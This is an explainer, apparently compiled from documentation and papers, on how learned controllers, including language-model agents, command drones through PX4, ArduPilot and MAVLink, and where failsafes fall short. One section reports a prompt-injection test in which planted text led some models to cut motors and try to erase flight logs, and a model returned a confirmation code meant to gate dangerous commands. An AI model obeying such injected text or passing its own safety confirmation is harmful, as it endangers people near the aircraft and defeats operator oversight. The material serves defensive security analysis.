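# Security risks of learned controllers commanding unmanned aircraft through flight-control interfaces

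## What are an autopilot and a learned controller?

An unmanned aircraft, or drone, has no pilot on board. People use small ones to photograph land, search for missing walkers, carry cargo, race and fight wars. The most popular kind is the multicopter, which is lifted by several upward-facing propellers and steers by changing their speeds. A person could not make those changes fast enough, so every multicopter carries an autopilot, which is software that estimates the aircraft's position and tilt, keeps it stable and controls its motors.

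Autopilots also accept commands from other software. This software used to be mostly map-based control programs and hand-written scripts, but now it is often a learned controller. A learned controller is any trained model whose output becomes a flight command, from a small neural network to a large language model. The change matters for security because a trained model can fail in ways that nobody programmed, and outsiders can influence it through the sensor data or text it receives. The autopilot will carry out a bad command if the command is well formed and within the autopilot's limits.

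Most of the public evidence concerns open-source autopilots. PX4 and ArduPilot are the two dominant ones and run on more than a million vehicles, according to *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026). Betaflight, a third, is popular with racing-drone pilots.

### The parts of the aircraft

The flight controller is a small circuit board that runs the autopilot using readings from sensors. PX4's *Basic Concepts*, an introductory guide, lists the minimum sensors as a gyroscope (which measures rotation), an accelerometer, a magnetic compass and a barometer for height. Any automatic flight mode also needs a source of global position, usually GPS. Many aircraft add a downward-facing distance sensor for smoother landings, or an optical-flow camera, which tracks the ground's movement beneath the aircraft and helps where there is no GPS. The flight controller sends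 a signal to each motor's electronic speed controller, which uses it to set the motor's power.

Larger or more automated drones also carry a second computer, called a companion computer, which usually runs Linux and handles work too demanding for the flight controller, such as computer vision. A cable or Wi-Fi link connects the two.

An unmanned aircraft commonly has two radio links to the ground. One connects to a pilot's hand-held transmitter, and the other, the telemetry link, connects to a ground station, the software an operator uses to send commands and watch the flight. The ground station and the companion computer both communicate with PX4 and ArduPilot using MAVLink, a message protocol that *An Overview of the Drone Open-Source Ecosystem* (Glossner, Murphy and Iancu, 2021) describes as widely used for commands and telemetry. PX4's developers note that on aircraft with a companion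 computer, traffic to the ground station usually passes through that computer. An intruder there could therefore interfere with both the commands going up and the reports coming down.

### Flight modes, arming and failsafes

A flight mode sets how much of the flying the autopilot does and whose commands it follows. In manual modes, a pilot moves the sticks and the autopilot assists to varying degrees. In autonomous modes, it takes off, lands, returns home or flies a stored route without a pilot's input. In one autonomous mode, outside software sets the autopilot's targets. PX4 calls this Offboard mode, and ArduPilot's equivalent is Guided mode. Most learned controllers send their commands through one of the two.

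Arming an aircraft gives its motors power, so its propellers can start turning at any moment. PX4 therefore does not arm an aircraft that fails its health checks, and it disarms an aircraft shortly after landing or if it does not take off soon enough. A pilot normally arms with a stick gesture, but a ground station can do it with a MAVLink message, so software can start a flight without anyone touching the transmitter.

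A failsafe responds automatically to a fault, for example by landing, holding position or flying home. PX4 has failsafes for a low battery, a poor position estimate, loss of the pilot's radio, telemetry link or companion computer, and a breach of the geofence, which is a boundary that software stops the aircraft from crossing. The operator chooses the response to the first fault, and separate built-in code determines what happens if another follows.

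Each of these responds to a condition the autopilot can measure. A companion computer that keeps sending valid commands to fly towards a wall inside the geofence triggers none of them. PX4 has a function that keeps the aircraft a set distance from obstacles, but PX4's *Parameter Reference* shows that it is off by default and works only in Position mode, in which a pilot steers with the sticks.

### The chain of control loops

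A control loop repeatedly compares a target, called a setpoint, with a measurement and outputs a correction. The measurement comes from an estimator, a program that combines sensor readings into one estimate of the aircraft's state.

A multicopter needs several control loops because its propellers push only along the aircraft's own vertical axis. It has to lean to travel sideways, rotate to lean, and run some motors faster than others to rotate. PX4's *Controller Diagrams* shows these loops as a cascade, in which the output of each loop becomes the setpoint of the next.

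| Stage | What it works from | What it puts out | Updates per second in PX4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position loop | Target and estimated position | A velocity | 100 |
| Velocity loop | Target and estimated velocity | An acceleration, which PX4 converts to a tilt and a total thrust | 100 |
| Attitude loop | Target and estimated tilt and heading | A rotation rate about each axis | 200 |
| Rate loop | Target and measured rotation rate | A torque (turning force) about each axis | 400 |
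| Mixer | Torques and total thrust | A command for each motor | 400 |

These are default rates, and they vary with hardware and settings. One user in the PX4 forum thread *Changing the Frequency of the Position Controller to 100Hz* measured the position, attitude and rate loops on a particular board at 100, 200 and 800 updates a second. ArduPilot's rate loop normally runs at the same rate as its main loop, for example 400 updates a second. From version 4.7 of the multicopter software, it can run at up to 4,000, according to ArduPilot's *Aggressive Rate Loop Tuning*, which recommends the faster setting for very agile aircraft. Bitcraze's *Controllers in the Crazyflie* describes the same four levels of control in the Crazyflie, a small open-source research drone.

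The inner loops run fastest because rotation changes fastest. A half-second pause in a multicopter's position loop makes it drift a little, while the same pause in its rate loop can make it tumble.

### Ten metres north

Suppose a PX4 multicopter is hovering, facing north, and outside software sends it a single new target ten metres ahead. The default values in PX4's parameter list are enough for a rough calculation of what each loop does in the first instant. The calculation keeps only the main term of each loop, which is proportional to the error.

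1. **Position.** The loop multiplies the error by 0.95. Ten metres gives a target velocity of 9.5 metres per second, which is under the limit of 12.
2. **Velocity.** The aircraft is still at rest, so the velocity error is the full 9.5. Multiplying by 1.8 gives an acceleration of 17.1 metres per second squared, about one and three-quarter times gravity.
3. **Tilt.** To hold its height while accelerating sideways at *a*, a multicopter must lean at an angle θ with tan θ = *a*/*g*, where *g* is 9.81. Here that comes to 60 degrees. PX4 cuts it to its limit of 45.
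4. **Attitude.** The tilt error is 45 degrees, or 0.785 radians. Multiplying by 4.0 gives a rotation rate of 3.14 radians per second, or 180 degrees per second, against a limit of 220.
5. **Rotation rate.** The aircraft is not yet turning, so the error is 3.14. Multiplying by 0.15 gives a torque command of about 0.47, on a scale that normally ends at 1.
6. **Mixer.** The rear motors speed up, the front motors slow down, and the nose drops.

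The mixing step converts the wanted forces and torques, *m*, into motor commands, *u*. A matrix *B* describes how motor commands produce forces and torques on a particular airframe, so that *m* = *Bu*. *Overview of multicopter control from sensors to motors* (Grob and Bresciani, 2020) explains that PX4 reverses this relationship with the pseudo-inverse of the matrix, *u* = *B*⁺*m*. Total thrust must also rise when the aircraft leans, because part of the thrust then pushes it sideways. At 45 degrees, the aircraft needs about 41 per cent more thrust than in a hover to stay at the same height.

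The position loop commands a lower speed as the aircraft nears its target. If the aircraft has four metres left and is moving at 6 metres per second, the loop commands only 3.8 metres per second. The velocity error is then minus 2.2 metres per second, and the aircraft leans back by about 22 degrees to brake.

Real flights are usually gentler than this. In missions and similar automatic modes, PX4 first plans a smooth path, with a default cruising speed of 5 metres per second and a default acceleration of 3 metres per second squared. That acceleration requires a lean of only about 17 degrees. PX4's diagrams also show a filter that smooths the tilt target before it reaches the attitude loop.

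Along the way, the autopilot applied limits on speed, tilt and rotation rate. These limits govern how the aircraft flies, but they don't take into account whether ten metres north is a sensible place to go or who chose it. The autopilot would do the same calculations if a crowd were standing there.

### Three kinds of learned controller

Learned controllers differ in where they join this chain, and the point of entry decides which of the autopilot's limits still apply to them.

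A policy is a trained neural network that maps the aircraft's measured state to a control command at each step. It replaces one or more of the control loops. For instance, a policy that outputs rotation rates replaces the position, velocity and attitude loops, leaving only the rate loop and the mixer beneath it. A policy has to run about as fast as the loops it replaces, so it is usually a small network on the aircraft itself. Replacing loops can also remove protection. PX4 applies its 45-degree tilt limit in modes that control velocity or acceleration, so a policy that sends rotation rates bypasses it. If such a policy goes wrong, the aircraft can turn upside down before any slower check runs.

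A perception model uses camera images or other sensor data to pick out an object or a place, such as a vehicle to follow or a clear patch of ground to land on. Other software turns that choice into a setpoint. Every control loop stays in place and the aircraft flies normally, but the model may choose the wrong destination. If it labels a pond as a lawn, the autopilot will land the aircraft in the pond.

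The highest-level controller is a language-model agent, a language model that flies the aircraft by calling software functions such as "take off" or "go to this point", usually from a computer on the ground. Ramos Silva and Burke's DroneServer offers a model 98 such functions and passes the resulting commands to PX4 or ArduPilot over MAVLink. The model in that system does not close any control loop. It gets information about the aircraft only through the telemetry it requests, and only the text of the conversation carries over between turns.

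A language model is also slow. Ramos Silva and Burke measured a median of 0.6 to 3.1 seconds per turn, depending on the model, with no upper bound on how long a turn can take. During a median turn, PX4's rate loop runs 240 to 1,240 times, and an aircraft at the default cruising speed covers 3 to 15 metres. A language model can therefore choose the next waypoint but is too slow to recover a falling aircraft. Ramos Silva and Burke concluded that emergency stops and anything else with a deadline belong in simpler software underneath the model.

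One drone can carry more than one kind of learned controller. For example, a language model may choose the field to search while a perception model picks the landing spot. An error in either model reaches the autopilot as an ordinary setpoint.

### Safety and security

Ramos Silva and Burke distinguish safety from security. Safety means preventing the aircraft from doing harm, whoever gave the command, while security means preventing anyone without authority from giving commands. If an operator's own model misreads a map and flies the aircraft into a mast, that is a safety failure without an intruder. A security failure can occur without any damage, such as when a stranger gets into the radio link and orders a gentle landing in an empty field.

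For safety, DroneServer checks every command against fixed limits on altitude, speed and location. For security, it ran inside a private encrypted network and accepted commands only from software that had logged in with the right permissions.

A learned controller can undo this separation, because an outsider may be able to steer it without access to the command link. Ramos Silva and Burke tested this in simulation using prompt injection (planting text in a language model's input so that the model treats it as an instruction). The planted text contained commands to cut the motors, climb to 5,000 metres and erase the flight logs. Two of the eleven models in the main trials carried out a destructive command. One of them, xAI's Grok 4.20 with reasoning turned off, cut the motors in all ten of its trials.

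The login check could not have caught this, because the command came from the software authorized to send commands. As a safety step, DroneServer answered dangerous requests with a warning and a one-time code, and acted only if the code came back. But the warning and code went to the model, which sent the code back. DroneServer did, however, refuse the climb every time a model requested it, because no code overrides the altitude limit.

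In Grok's trials, the simulated aircraft was on the ground and disarmed, but the result shows that a planted instruction can make a properly authorised controller send a motor command. A multicopter that receives the same command in flight loses the thrust that holds it up.

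## What can outside software command an autopilot to do?

A learned controller mostly sends the autopilot setpoints, which steer the aircraft. A program with a link to the autopilot can also cut the motors, and it can usually change settings, start the motors or restart the autopilot over the same link.

MAVLink has a small set of common messages for steering. An outside program can use them to set a target position, velocity, acceleration or attitude (the aircraft's tilt and heading), according to MAVLink's *Offboard Control Interface*. PX4 generally obeys these messages only in Offboard mode, and ArduPilot only in Guided mode. PX4 also accepts setpoints (target values) through ROS 2, a popular robotics framework in which separate programs, called nodes, exchange messages.

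### PX4's seven levels

PX4's *Offboard Mode (Generic/All Frames)* lists seven levels in the chain of control loops at which outside software can send setpoints. A setpoint bypasses every loop above its level and the limits those loops apply. In the table, a setpoint at each level also bypasses everything listed in the rows above.

| What the software sends | What PX4 still runs | Estimate PX4 requires | What the aircraft loses |
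|---|---|---|---|
| Position | All loops | Position | Nothing |
| Velocity | Velocity, attitude and rate loops, mixer | Velocity | Slowing down near a target and holding a fixed spot |
| Acceleration | Conversion to tilt, attitude and rate loops, mixer | Attitude | The speed limit, 12 metres per second by default |
| Attitude and thrust | Attitude and rate loops, mixer | Attitude | The 45-degree tilt limit and automatic control of height |
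| Rotation rate and thrust | Rate loop, mixer | Rotation rate | The rotation-rate limit and self-levelling |
| Thrust and torque | Mixer | None | All stabilisation |
| Individual motor outputs | Nothing | None | The mixer's knowledge of the airframe |

With a position setpoint, the outside program chooses only the destination, and PX4 flies there within its own limits and stops. A velocity setpoint has no end point, so the aircraft keeps moving until another setpoint arrives. An acceleration setpoint lets speed build up. Ignoring air resistance, a hovering aircraft that accelerates at a steady 3 metres per second squared reaches 15 metres per second in five seconds and 30 in ten.

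When outside software commands attitude, it also sets the thrust, so the aircraft can stay level and still sink into the ground. When it commands rotation rates, nothing in PX4 brings the aircraft back upright. Thrust-and-torque commands and individual motor commands bypass all of PX4's control loops, so the software has to keep the aircraft stable itself. For multicopters, rotation rates are the lowest-level commands PX4 supports over MAVLink, so an outside program needs ROS 2 to send thrust-and-torque or motor commands. PX4's neural control mode runs the neural network on the flight controller, so it doesn't need a link to outside software.

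Some fault checks also depend on the command level. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* describes a failsafe that responds to a poor position estimate, but only in modes that need a position. A second check compares the aircraft's tilt with its target, but only in modes that control attitude. Version 1.18 adds a check for unexpected loss of height, which works only in modes that control height. A policy that sends rotation rates would therefore fly without any of the three. PX4 also disables its in-flight response to a detected flip by default, so the tilt check offers little protection to any controller until an operator enables that response.

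The required estimates vary between PX4 versions. For version 1.17, PX4's *Offboard Mode (Generic/All Frames)* lists a velocity estimate as required for acceleration setpoints, and no estimate for attitude or rotation-rate setpoints. One version may therefore reject a controller that another accepts.

A programming mistake can also change the control level. A ROS 2 controller declares its level in one message and sends the setpoint in another. For position, velocity and acceleration, PX4 chooses which loop to run based on which setpoint fields contain numbers, regardless of the declared level. Software using velocity control must therefore set the position fields to "not a number". If it leaves them at zero, PX4 runs the position loop and flies the aircraft towards the origin of its local map.

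### ArduPilot's Guided mode

An operator using ArduPilot's Guided mode can click a point on a map, and the aircraft will fly there, hover and wait for another target, according to ArduPilot's *Guided Mode*. Companion computers and scripts can also use the mode this way. The default top speed is 10 metres per second.

ArduPilot's *Copter Commands in Guided Mode* lists targets for position, velocity, acceleration, attitude and rotation rate. Each bypasses much the same control loops as its PX4 counterpart. The list has no setpoints for torque or individual motors, so commands from a Guided-mode controller always pass through ArduPilot's rate loop and mixer.

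ArduPilot also keeps more control of height. An attitude message has a thrust field, but by default ArduPilot treats the value as a climb rate. A value of 0.5 holds the current height, while 1 climbs and 0 descends, each at its configured speed. If an option is set to make ArduPilot treat the value as actual thrust, a controller that still sends 0 to request a gentle descent would shut off the throttle, and the aircraft would fall.

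Other options give the outside controller more control by removing protections. One stops the pilot from turning the aircraft with the transmitter while it is in Guided mode. Two more switch off ArduPilot's correction of horizontal position and velocity errors, for use when the outside controller already corrects them. If that controller's correction is faulty, ArduPilot no longer makes up for it. Another option adds protection by making ArduPilot plan a smooth path to each position target and allowing its obstacle-avoidance planners to work. However, the controller can then no longer update the target quickly, which may discourage developers of fast-reacting controllers from using this option.

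A variant called Guided_NoGPS works without a position estimate. It accepts only attitude messages, and the aircraft cannot hold its position.

In ArduPilot's Guided mode, velocity, acceleration and attitude commands time out after three seconds. The developers recommend resending velocity and acceleration commands every second. If these time out, the aircraft slows to a stop. If an attitude command times out, the aircraft levels itself and holds its height. A level multicopter has no sideways thrust to brake with, so it will coast for some distance if it was moving fast.

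### Betaflight and vendor development kits

Betaflight has no direct equivalent of Offboard mode. A companion computer usually imitates the pilot by sending stick positions, either as if it were a radio receiver or through Betaflight's serial protocol, MSP. The flight mode determines whether a stick position means a tilt (Angle mode) or a rotation rate (Acro mode). Most autonomous racing systems that use Betaflight therefore do their own navigation and leave only the fast inner loop to the autopilot.

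Makers of closed commercial drones usually give outside software less control. For example, an app can use the "virtual stick" commands in DJI's Mobile SDK to set the aircraft's tilt or speed, its heading, and its height or climb rate, but DJI's own software still controls the motors. Outside developers cannot inspect that software, so it is harder to establish exactly which limits apply to a given command.

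### PX4's proof-of-life rule

To control PX4, outside software must show that it is running by sending a "proof of life" signal at least twice a second. Any supported MAVLink setpoint message counts as this signal. In ROS 2, the signal is a separate message, often called a heartbeat. The software must start sending the signal before PX4 will enter Offboard mode, and PX4 version 1.17 requires more than a second of it first.

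If the signal stops, PX4 leaves Offboard mode after a timeout, which is 1.0 second by default and which the operator can set from 0 to 60 seconds. The operator also chooses what happens next, such as holding position, landing, returning home or stopping the motors. The default is Position mode, which hands the aircraft to a human pilot, so it is a poor choice for a flight with no pilot at the transmitter. PX4 has a separate failsafe for lost manual control, which sends the aircraft home by default, but operators can exempt Offboard mode from it.

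A pilot who sees a problem may want to take over before any timeout. In Offboard mode, PX4 doesn't use the sticks for steering, but the pilot can still change modes with a switch. PX4's *Offboard Control* recommends an override that switches the aircraft to Position mode as soon as the pilot moves the sticks. Version 1.17 enables this override by default in automatic modes but not in Offboard mode. Version 1.18 introduces an override based on how fast the sticks move. By default, it triggers when a stick moves through half its travel in about half a second.

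### How far the aircraft goes before the failsafe acts

Suppose a multicopter is flying at 15 metres per second when its companion computer loses power. This is above PX4's default speed limit, so either the operator has raised the limit or the controller is sending tilts. With the default timeout, the aircraft travels

15 × 1.0 = 15 metres

before PX4 reacts. It then has to brake. PX4 gives the nominal stopping distance for a multicopter as *v*²/2*a*. With the default horizontal acceleration of 3 metres per second squared, that is

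15² / (2 × 3) = 37.5 metres.

The total is 52.5 metres, and a tailwind would add to it. This assumes that the aircraft enters Hold mode, or enters Position mode with the pilot leaving the sticks centred. With the longest permitted timeout, 60 seconds, the aircraft would cover 900 metres before it began to brake. At the same speed, it would travel 45 metres during ArduPilot's default timeout of three seconds.

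A one-second delay before the failsafe acts is very long for a policy that sends rotation rates. In the earlier calculation of a flight ten metres north, PX4's attitude loop briefly commanded 180 degrees per second. If a policy sends that rate and its software then crashes, the rate loop keeps following the command, and the aircraft is upside down by the time the failsafe acts.

### A live controller can still be wrong

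PX4's rule detects when commands stop arriving but does almost nothing to check whether they make sense. PX4 does reject an attitude message if its orientation value is zero or not a finite number, and it does not count such a message as evidence that the outside software is still running.

A command with the wrong sign can still satisfy the rule. PX4 measures position in metres north, east and down, so a point five metres above the start has a vertical value of minus 5. ROS 2 software normally measures height upwards, and PX4's *ROS 2 Offboard Control Example* warns that nothing converts between the two automatically. A controller that sends plus 5 ten times a second commands the aircraft to fly to a point five metres underground, yet Offboard mode stays active without a fault.

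If the outside software freezes, whether PX4 detects it can depend on the connection. With MAVLink, the setpoints themselves show that the software is still running, so PX4 should detect when they stop. With ROS 2, the heartbeat is separate from the setpoints. PX4's *OffboardControlMode (UORB message)* defines the heartbeat as a timestamp and seven yes-or-no flags, one for each level of control, with no setpoint values. PX4's developers state that missing ROS 2 setpoints do not trigger a failsafe as long as the heartbeat continues.

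A ROS 2 controller that has hung can therefore still appear to be working, depending on which part hung. In PX4's example, one timer sends both the heartbeat and the setpoint every tenth of a second. If the whole program freezes, the heartbeat stops and the failsafe acts. But the example's documentation suggests taking the setpoint from another node, which suits a neural network that needs its own program. If the network hangs there, the timer keeps sending the heartbeat and resends the last setpoint with a new timestamp. The same failure occurs if a developer puts the heartbeat in its own small program.

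The outcome then depends on the last setpoint. If it was a position, the aircraft flies there and hovers, which may be harmless. If it was a velocity, the aircraft keeps flying in the same direction until a pilot, the geofence, a low battery or an obstacle stops it.

Developers sometimes build a milder version of this fault by accident. *Offboard Control with PX4 & ROS 2 (Micro XRCE-DDS)*, a developer's forum post, describes a common beginner's method for entering Offboard mode, in which a loop sends setpoints and pauses between them. The loop occupies the thread that the node needs for its other work, so PX4 receives a steady stream of setpoints from a node that temporarily can't process anything else.

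MAVLink users can have the same problem if a library sends the messages for them. MAVSDK, a widely used library for controlling drones from ordinary programs, automatically resends setpoints 20 times a second, according to its *Offboard Control* page. In the forum thread *Offboard mode is not dropped*, a user reported that after one application in a chain crashed, their software stopped supplying new setpoints. They expected the drone to return home, but MAVSDK kept resending setpoints and the drone flew straight on. This is one person's account, though it fits the documented behaviour. In another thread, *Offboard mode*, users offered to write an option that would require the application to send its own setpoints, and a MAVSDK developer welcomed the idea.

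Automatic resending keeps the aircraft in Offboard mode when the developer's program is briefly busy. With it, however, PX4 can detect only that the library is running. A developer can fix this by sending the heartbeat only while the model produces fresh output, so that if the model stalls, the heartbeat stops and PX4 triggers its failsafe.

Delayed commands are harder to detect than commands that stop entirely. In *AI Flight Integrity Observer*, a post announcing an open-source monitoring tool, the tool's developer added delays to a controller that flew a simulated PX4 aircraft in circles. The monitor compared the commands with the aircraft's movement and raised no warning at delays of up to 80 milliseconds. At 150 milliseconds it warned throughout the flight. At 300 milliseconds it also reported errors, and the mismatch it measured was about five times as large as without added delay. These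 delays are all far too short to trigger PX4's one-second timeout. The developer was testing their own tool in one simulated manoeuvre, so the thresholds may not carry over to other aircraft.

### Movement commands without a timeout

ArduPilot's developers have discussed a related danger, the flyaway, in which an aircraft keeps flying and nobody can bring it back. According to a feature request in ArduPilot's code repository, programmers who use ROS cannot easily tell which commands expire. The request describes a risk of a flyaway if a velocity or acceleration command has no timeout, especially if the aircraft also ignores its geofence.

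The request covers multicopters, planes and ground vehicles. It is for clearer documentation and for tests that show which commands need a timeout, whether the geofence stops a flyaway in Guided mode, and whether an aircraft can still be recovered after its companion computer fails or disconnects.

For multicopters, the three-second timeout partly addresses this concern because it covers velocity, acceleration and attitude commands. It does not cover position targets, which are meant to last. An operator who clicks on a map expects the aircraft to reach the point without further clicks. If a learned controller sends a target two kilometres away and then crashes, the aircraft can keep flying there. As in PX4, a timeout also does not protect against a program that keeps repeating an old command.

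### The powers beyond steering

Setpoints are a small part of what MAVLink allows. PX4's *MAVLink Security Hardening for Production Deployments* lists the other capabilities available to anyone who can send messages over an unsecured link. Ground stations use all of them in routine work.

| Power | Ordinary use | What a faulty or misled controller could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Change parameters | Tuning and setup | Raise speed limits, lengthen timeouts or disable the geofence |
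| Upload missions | Planning a survey | Replace the stored route |
| Read, write and delete files | Downloading flight logs | Erase the record of a flight |
| Open a command shell | Finding faults | Run the autopilot's maintenance commands |
| Read and write serial ports | Configuring attached devices | Interfere with a device such as a GPS receiver |
| Arm and disarm | Starting and ending a flight | Start the propellers near people |
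| Terminate the flight | Stopping an aircraft in an emergency | Cause a crash |
| Report battery status | Supporting batteries that send their own data | Trigger an emergency landing with a false low reading |
| Reboot | Applying new settings | Take the autopilot out of service while it restarts |

Access to parameters matters most for a learned controller, because many of PX4's protections are themselves parameters. A program with this access can change the Offboard timeout from 1 second to 60 seconds, choose a different response to a lost signal, or turn off the pilot's stick override. The aircraft then has weaker protection, though the program's later setpoints may look ordinary. Failsafe tests that the operator ran before take-off would not cover the new settings.

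A controller that only steers does not need to be able to reconfigure the aircraft, but it often can. One reason is that MAVLink carries all commands over the same connection. On an unsecured link, PX4 does not distinguish a ground station from any other sender. Message signing, an optional check that the sender holds a secret key, blocks senders without the key. But PX4's instructions have the operator install the same key on the ground station and the companion computer, so signing does not distinguish a program that should only steer from one that may reconfigure the aircraft.

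To fly an aircraft, a controller must also send more than setpoints, which have no effect until the aircraft is in Offboard mode and armed. In PX4's ROS 2 example, the program that steers the aircraft also does both, using a general command message that the PX4 project describes as "one of the simplest and most powerful ways" to control the autopilot. Take-off, landing and returning home usually work best in their own flight modes, so the software also needs permission to change modes. By default, PX4 will not arm unless it is connected to a ground station or a pilot's transmitter. This gives a person some means of taking over, but it does not limit what the program can send.

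Convenience adds to the problem, because connecting a general-purpose library to the autopilot brings in all of the library's functions, and removing the unnecessary ones takes extra work. DroneServer, for example, has 98 functions, far more than a language model needs to fly a drone to a point and take a photograph.

PX4 offers ROS 2 developers a more restricted interface, the PX4 ROS 2 Interface Library, which PX4's documentation recommends as safer than direct Offboard control. Developers use it to register new flight modes. According to PX4, these modes can send setpoints but cannot activate other modes. A person, a failsafe or a separate program has to activate the new mode. By default, PX4 also blocks registration of new modes while the aircraft is armed.

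The library helps prevent mistakes, but it does not confine a program that breaks its rules. A developer can still write a mode that sends commands directly to the motors. PX4 also cannot distinguish ROS 2 messages from its own internal ones in any flight mode. If a faulty program sends setpoints while a pilot is flying in Position mode, they can conflict with the autopilot's own, and PX4's developers warn that the result may be catastrophic. Leaving Offboard mode therefore does not always stop a ROS 2 controller from affecting the flight.

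## How is a learned controller connected to the autopilot?

A learned controller can run inside the autopilot's firmware, on a companion computer or on the ground. Its location affects how quickly its output reaches the motors, how large the model can be and whether the controller depends on a radio link.

### A network inside the firmware

Code inside PX4 can register a flight mode the same way an outside ROS 2 program can. The experimental module mc_nn_control does this to add a mode named Neural Control, which a pilot can select on the ground station or with a switch on the transmitter. In this mode, one small neural network replaces all of PX4's control loops and the mixer.

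According to PX4's *Neural Networks*, the network reads 15 numbers. Three give the distance to the target along each axis, six describe the aircraft's orientation, three give its velocity, and three its rotation rates. The network outputs four forces, one for each motor. The module rescales these to the range PX4 uses for motor commands, and no other controller adjusts them before they reach the motors.

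PX4's *Neural Network Module* explains how the module takes control:

1. It sends PX4 a request to register a flight mode and an arming check, and PX4 replies with an identification number for each.
2. It tells PX4 which of the normal controllers to switch off while the mode is active. This example replaces them all, including the mixer.
3. PX4 asks whether the mode has everything it needs. The module must reply, or PX4 marks the mode as unresponsive. The reply can list requirements, such as a position estimate, and PX4 refuses to enter the mode if one is missing.
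4. When someone selects the mode, the module starts running the network and sending motor commands.

Like the heartbeat in Offboard mode, the reply in step 3 shows only that the module is running.

A mode can also request that PX4 defer failsafes or stop disarming the aircraft automatically. Preventing automatic disarming has legitimate uses, because an autopilot that wrongly detects a landing may cut the motors in the air. But while failsafes are deferred, the network stays in control during a fault that would normally make PX4 land or fly home. The example module doesn't use this override, but a developer who adapts the module could add it.

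Developers have to add this module to the firmware build, so few aircraft will have it by accident. It takes up about 50 kilobytes, and developers may need to remove other features to make room. PX4's *TensorFlow Lite Micro (TFLM)* describes converting the trained network into source code and compiling it into the firmware. Changing the network therefore means rebuilding the firmware. PX4's release notes for version 1.17 describe the module as suitable for research and bench testing and "not a replacement for the production controller stack".

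Hegre, Rehberg and colleagues developed the module and flew it on a 1.2-kilogram quadcopter (*A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers*, 2025). Their network has two hidden layers, with 64 and 32 units, and about 3,200 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). One pass through the network took 93.4 microseconds on the flight controller, or 137.6 including the time to prepare inputs and outputs. The module ran after every gyroscope update, 650 times a second, so it used about 9 per cent of the processor's time.

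The team took off in PX4's Position mode, switched to the network in the air, flew a square, and switched back to Position mode to land. The aircraft followed the square about as well as in simulation. The motor commands matched the simulation less closely, probably because the simulator's motor response times were inaccurate.

The flight took place indoors, where external motion-capture cameras measured the aircraft's position much more accurately than GPS would. The network never had to take off or land. The test shows that a flight controller can run such a network fast enough, but it provides little evidence about how the network would handle wind, poor position estimates or unusual manoeuvres.

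### One policy for many aircraft

The network in mc_nn_control was trained for one airframe, and PX4's developers recommend training a new network for a different aircraft. RAPTOR, a policy with only 2,084 parameters, is designed to avoid this retraining by inferring how an aircraft responds while flying it.

Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025), in *RAPTOR*, trained it in two stages. They first generated 1,000 simulated quadcopters with masses from 20 grams to 5 kilograms and maximum thrusts from 1.5 to 5 times the aircraft's weight. For each one, they trained a separate "teacher" network by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. The reward at each step was

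*r* = 1.5 − ‖*p*‖ − 0.2 arccos(1 − |*q*<sub>z</sub>|) − ‖*a*<sub>t</sub> − *a*<sub>t−1</sub>‖ − 100*c*.

Here *p* is the distance from the target, *q*<sub>z</sub> measures the heading error, and *a*<sub>t</sub> and *a*<sub>t−1</sub> are the current and previous motor commands. The term *c* is 1 when the attempt ends because the aircraft goes too far from the target, moves too fast or spins too fast, and 0 otherwise. The teacher therefore gets the highest reward by staying in the air, reaching the target and changing the motor commands gradually.

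In the second stage, a single small "student" network flew all 1,000 simulated aircraft and learned to copy what each aircraft's teacher would have done. The student's input did not identify the aircraft, so it had to infer which one it was flying from how the aircraft responded to its earlier commands, using a memory of 16 numbers. Eschmann and colleagues tested this by predicting each simulated aircraft's thrust-to-weight ratio from the memory alone, and a linear formula explained about 95 per cent of the variation. The whole training process took about 36 hours on one laptop.

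The resulting policy reads position, orientation, velocity, rotation rates and its previous motor commands, and outputs four new motor commands. Eschmann and colleagues tested it without retraining on ten real quadcopters weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms. On a figure-eight course that took 5.5 seconds per lap, the average error was 0.20 metres. On one small drone, RAPTOR had an error of 0.19 metres, compared with 0.17 metres for a policy trained specifically for that aircraft.

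RAPTOR also handled conditions absent from its training. It controlled a quadcopter fitted with a mix of two- and three-bladed propellers. When someone hit a drone from below with a tool, tilting it by more than 90 degrees, RAPTOR recovered control, although the drone lost height. Outdoors, it flew a drone at up to 10 metres per second in winds of about 7 metres per second.

The RAPTOR policy relies heavily on velocity readings to infer which aircraft it is flying. Some of the smaller aircraft bobbed up and down, and the researchers reproduced this in simulation by delaying the velocity reading by 10 to 30 milliseconds. RAPTOR is good at reaching a target, but its reward has no term for obstacles, people or boundaries, so other software has to make sure the target is safe.

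PX4 version 1.18 includes RAPTOR as another experimental module. Unlike mc_nn_control, it accepts setpoints from outside software over MAVLink, according to PX4's *Neural Network Control*. If no setpoint arrives for 200 milliseconds, a fifth of PX4's default Offboard timeout, the module uses the aircraft's current position as the target. The same policy flies the resulting hover, so this fallback doesn't help if the policy itself fails.

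PX4's *RAPTOR* recommends testing the learned controller's flight mode with a spring-loaded switch, which returns the aircraft to a normal flight mode when the pilot lets go. The developers reported no crashes in their experiments and flew in a straight line at more than 17 metres per second. The RAPTOR module loads the policy from the flight controller's memory card, and developers can upload a new one over MAVLink without rebuilding the firmware. An intruder with MAVLink file access could replace the policy the same way.

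### A policy on a companion computer

A policy on a companion computer must send its commands to the autopilot over a link. *E2E-Fly* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for training such policies and flying them on quadcopters that use Betaflight.

For hovering, the policy reads 13 numbers that describe the aircraft's position relative to the target, its velocity, its orientation and its rotation rates. For racing, it also gets the position of a second gate, and for racing among obstacles it gets a 64-by-64-pixel depth image. In every task, it outputs a total thrust and three rotation rates, 30 times a second. Betaflight's rate loop and mixer turn these into motor commands.

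A software package called betaflight-ctrl connects the learned policy to the Betaflight autopilot. It first makes the aircraft climb to a set height and hover, and an operator can hand control to the policy only after that. The operator can return the aircraft to the hover at any time, and the package does so automatically if it detects a hazard or the aircraft deviates too far from its expected behaviour. This protects against a policy that behaves badly, but the package runs outside Betaflight, so if the computer hosting it crashes, the aircraft loses both the policy and the fallback hover.

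Sun and colleagues built one aircraft with a computer on board and another that received its commands from a computer on the ground. The communication delay was less than 30 milliseconds on the first and about 90 on the second. An aircraft rotating at 180 degrees per second turns about 5 degrees in 30 milliseconds and 16 degrees in 90, so when a command arrives, the aircraft's angle may be quite different from the one the policy measured.

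The researchers added the same delay to the simulator so that the policy learned to allow for it. They warn that leaving a delay out of training can cause rapid oscillations or a complete loss of control. A policy trained this way is matched to a particular link, and it may fly poorly if interference or heavy traffic slows that link.

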